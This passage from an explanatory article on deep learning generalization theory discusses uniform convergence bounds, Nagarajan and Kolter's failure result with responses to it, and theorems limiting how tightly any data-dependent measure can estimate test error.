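The original paper claimed this convergence under slightly weaker conditions than earlier work. After Alexander Tsigler found an error, Negrea and colleagues adopted the conditions under which Peter Bartlett and colleagues had already proved the same convergence. The result therefore explains a known guarantee in a new way and shows which part of it uniform convergence can explain.

The other example imitates the bad dataset. Inputs are strings of d bits, and the classifier is correct everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 40 bits and 10,000 examples, its test error is below one in 100 million. But any uniform bound for it averages more than 0.9999, because it gets all the opposites wrong. The substitute discards the first k bits of every training input and averages over all the ways of filling them in, so its errors no longer fall precisely on the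 opposites. Discarding 20 of the 40 bits gives a bound of 0.07 on the gap, and discarding 30 gives 0.00005.

Forgetting everything would give an even smaller bound, but that bound would explain nothing, because the substitute would be a fixed average of all possible classifiers and its test error would equal the average error that the bound was meant to explain. Negrea and colleagues warn about this. In the bit-string example, one can also find the test error directly, without any learning theory. The method is a sound way around the theorem, but whoever applies it must still find a useful substitute for an ordinary trained network, which is the hard step.

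### Is the result fatal to this kind of theory?

On 25 April 2026, LawrenceC wrote in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that the classical theory had arguably been killed by a 2016 paper in which Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit random labels, though he admitted some exaggeration. The next day, LawrenceC published *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post about Nagarajan and Kolter's result, on the Alignment Forum. PulseAugur's *Papers challenge deep learning theory with generalization bound critiques* summarizes the second post as describing a further blow to data-dependent bounds.

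In a follow-up post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC credits mean-field theory and related work with real progress, including a method for transferring training settings between networks of different widths. But LawrenceC also writes that both results "remain genuinely damning for the older PAC-Bayes / uniform-convergence approaches", and that mean-field theory does not address the puzzles they raised.

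This judgement is defensible for bounds on the original network when they are taken as a complete explanation, but it goes too far for uniform convergence in general. The failure theorems cover particular high-dimensional data distributions, and the worst measured trends depend on small batches. Lei and Xie's later bound is below 1 for very wide two-layer networks on easy tasks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to recent bounds that become tighter as the number of parameters increases.

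Uniform convergence is also still useful as one step in a longer proof. In the comments on LawrenceC's follow-up, one commenter expected to prove, with Dmitry Vaintrob, that Bayesian networks generalize under suitable scalings. Vaintrob and Hänni's 2026 theorem on mean-field Bayesian networks is such a result. Its proof applies uniform convergence to a small substitute for the infinite network, much as Negrea and colleagues do with their substitutes.

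### Limits on any tight bound

A more general obstacle also applies to bounds that do not use uniform convergence. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a bound can be close to the true test error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. It considers bounds computed from only the training set and the trained function, which is how most norm and margin bounds are used.

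The answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If n is at most half the VC dimension, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49 percent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

A simple case shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose there are as many possible inputs as the VC dimension, all equally likely, and the training set contains at most half of them. The trained function fits the training labels. On the remaining inputs, the true labels may all agree with the function, giving an error of 0, or they may be random, like fair coin tosses, giving an error of at least about 1/4. The training set and the trained function are the same in both cases, so any single estimate must miss one of the two errors by at least about 1/8. A guaranteed upper bound must be at least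 as large as the larger error.

Wide networks easily meet the condition on n. But the theorem rules out a bound that is tight in every case, and explaining ordinary training does not require such a bound. A norm-based bound could still be tight for the networks that gradient descent finds on photographs and loose elsewhere. Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers norm-based bounds for large networks, though they acknowledge that other researchers read it differently.

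Even an estimate that takes the algorithm into account can be far off. Suppose an algorithm learns a suitable subset of the parities (products of some of the input signs) from too few examples to identify an arbitrary parity. The training data may fit both a parity inside the subset and one outside it. The algorithm makes no errors if the true rule is the parity inside, but does no better than chance if it is the one outside. Its error rate could therefore be 0 or 1/2, and any estimate from the training data must be off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases. For a similar problem with 11 labels, this unavoidable estimation error rises to about 0.45. Gastpar and colleagues recommend proving bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data distribution, where these limits do not apply.

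*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same ambiguity. The sample has n data points, each with 2ⁿ + 1 binary coordinates. One coordinate, chosen at random, is always 1, and the rest are fair coin tosses. The algorithm selects a coordinate with the highest average in the sample. With probability about 37 percent, exactly one of the coin-toss coordinates is 1 in all n data points. The sample then can't distinguish it from the coordinate that is always 1, so the true average of the selected coordinate is equally likely to be 1 or 1/2. No method can estimate this average with a mean squared error below 1/64, however large n is.

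Their positive results rely on stability. If removing one training example rarely changes a predictor's errors, then training without each example in turn and testing on the one left out gives an accurate estimate of the test error, even when the training error is useless as an estimate.

Feldman and colleagues also study predictors that combine a base classifier with a memorized list of exceptions. Such a predictor always has zero training error. Its test error is the probability that a new input is both absent from the training set and misclassified by the base classifier. They estimate this probability by the fraction of training examples that occur only once and that the base classifier gets wrong. If there are 200 of these among 10,000 examples, the estimate is 2 percent. When the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension v and there are n training examples, the mean squared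 error of the estimate is at most of order v ln(n/v)/n.

This resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's picture of a simple rule with memorized details, and here a good estimate exists. But computing it requires knowing which part of the network is the base classifier and which part is memory, and an ordinary trained network isn't divided that way. Even an accurate estimate may not explain why a network generalizes. Gastpar and colleagues point out that a held-out validation set measures test error well but gives little insight into the reason for it.
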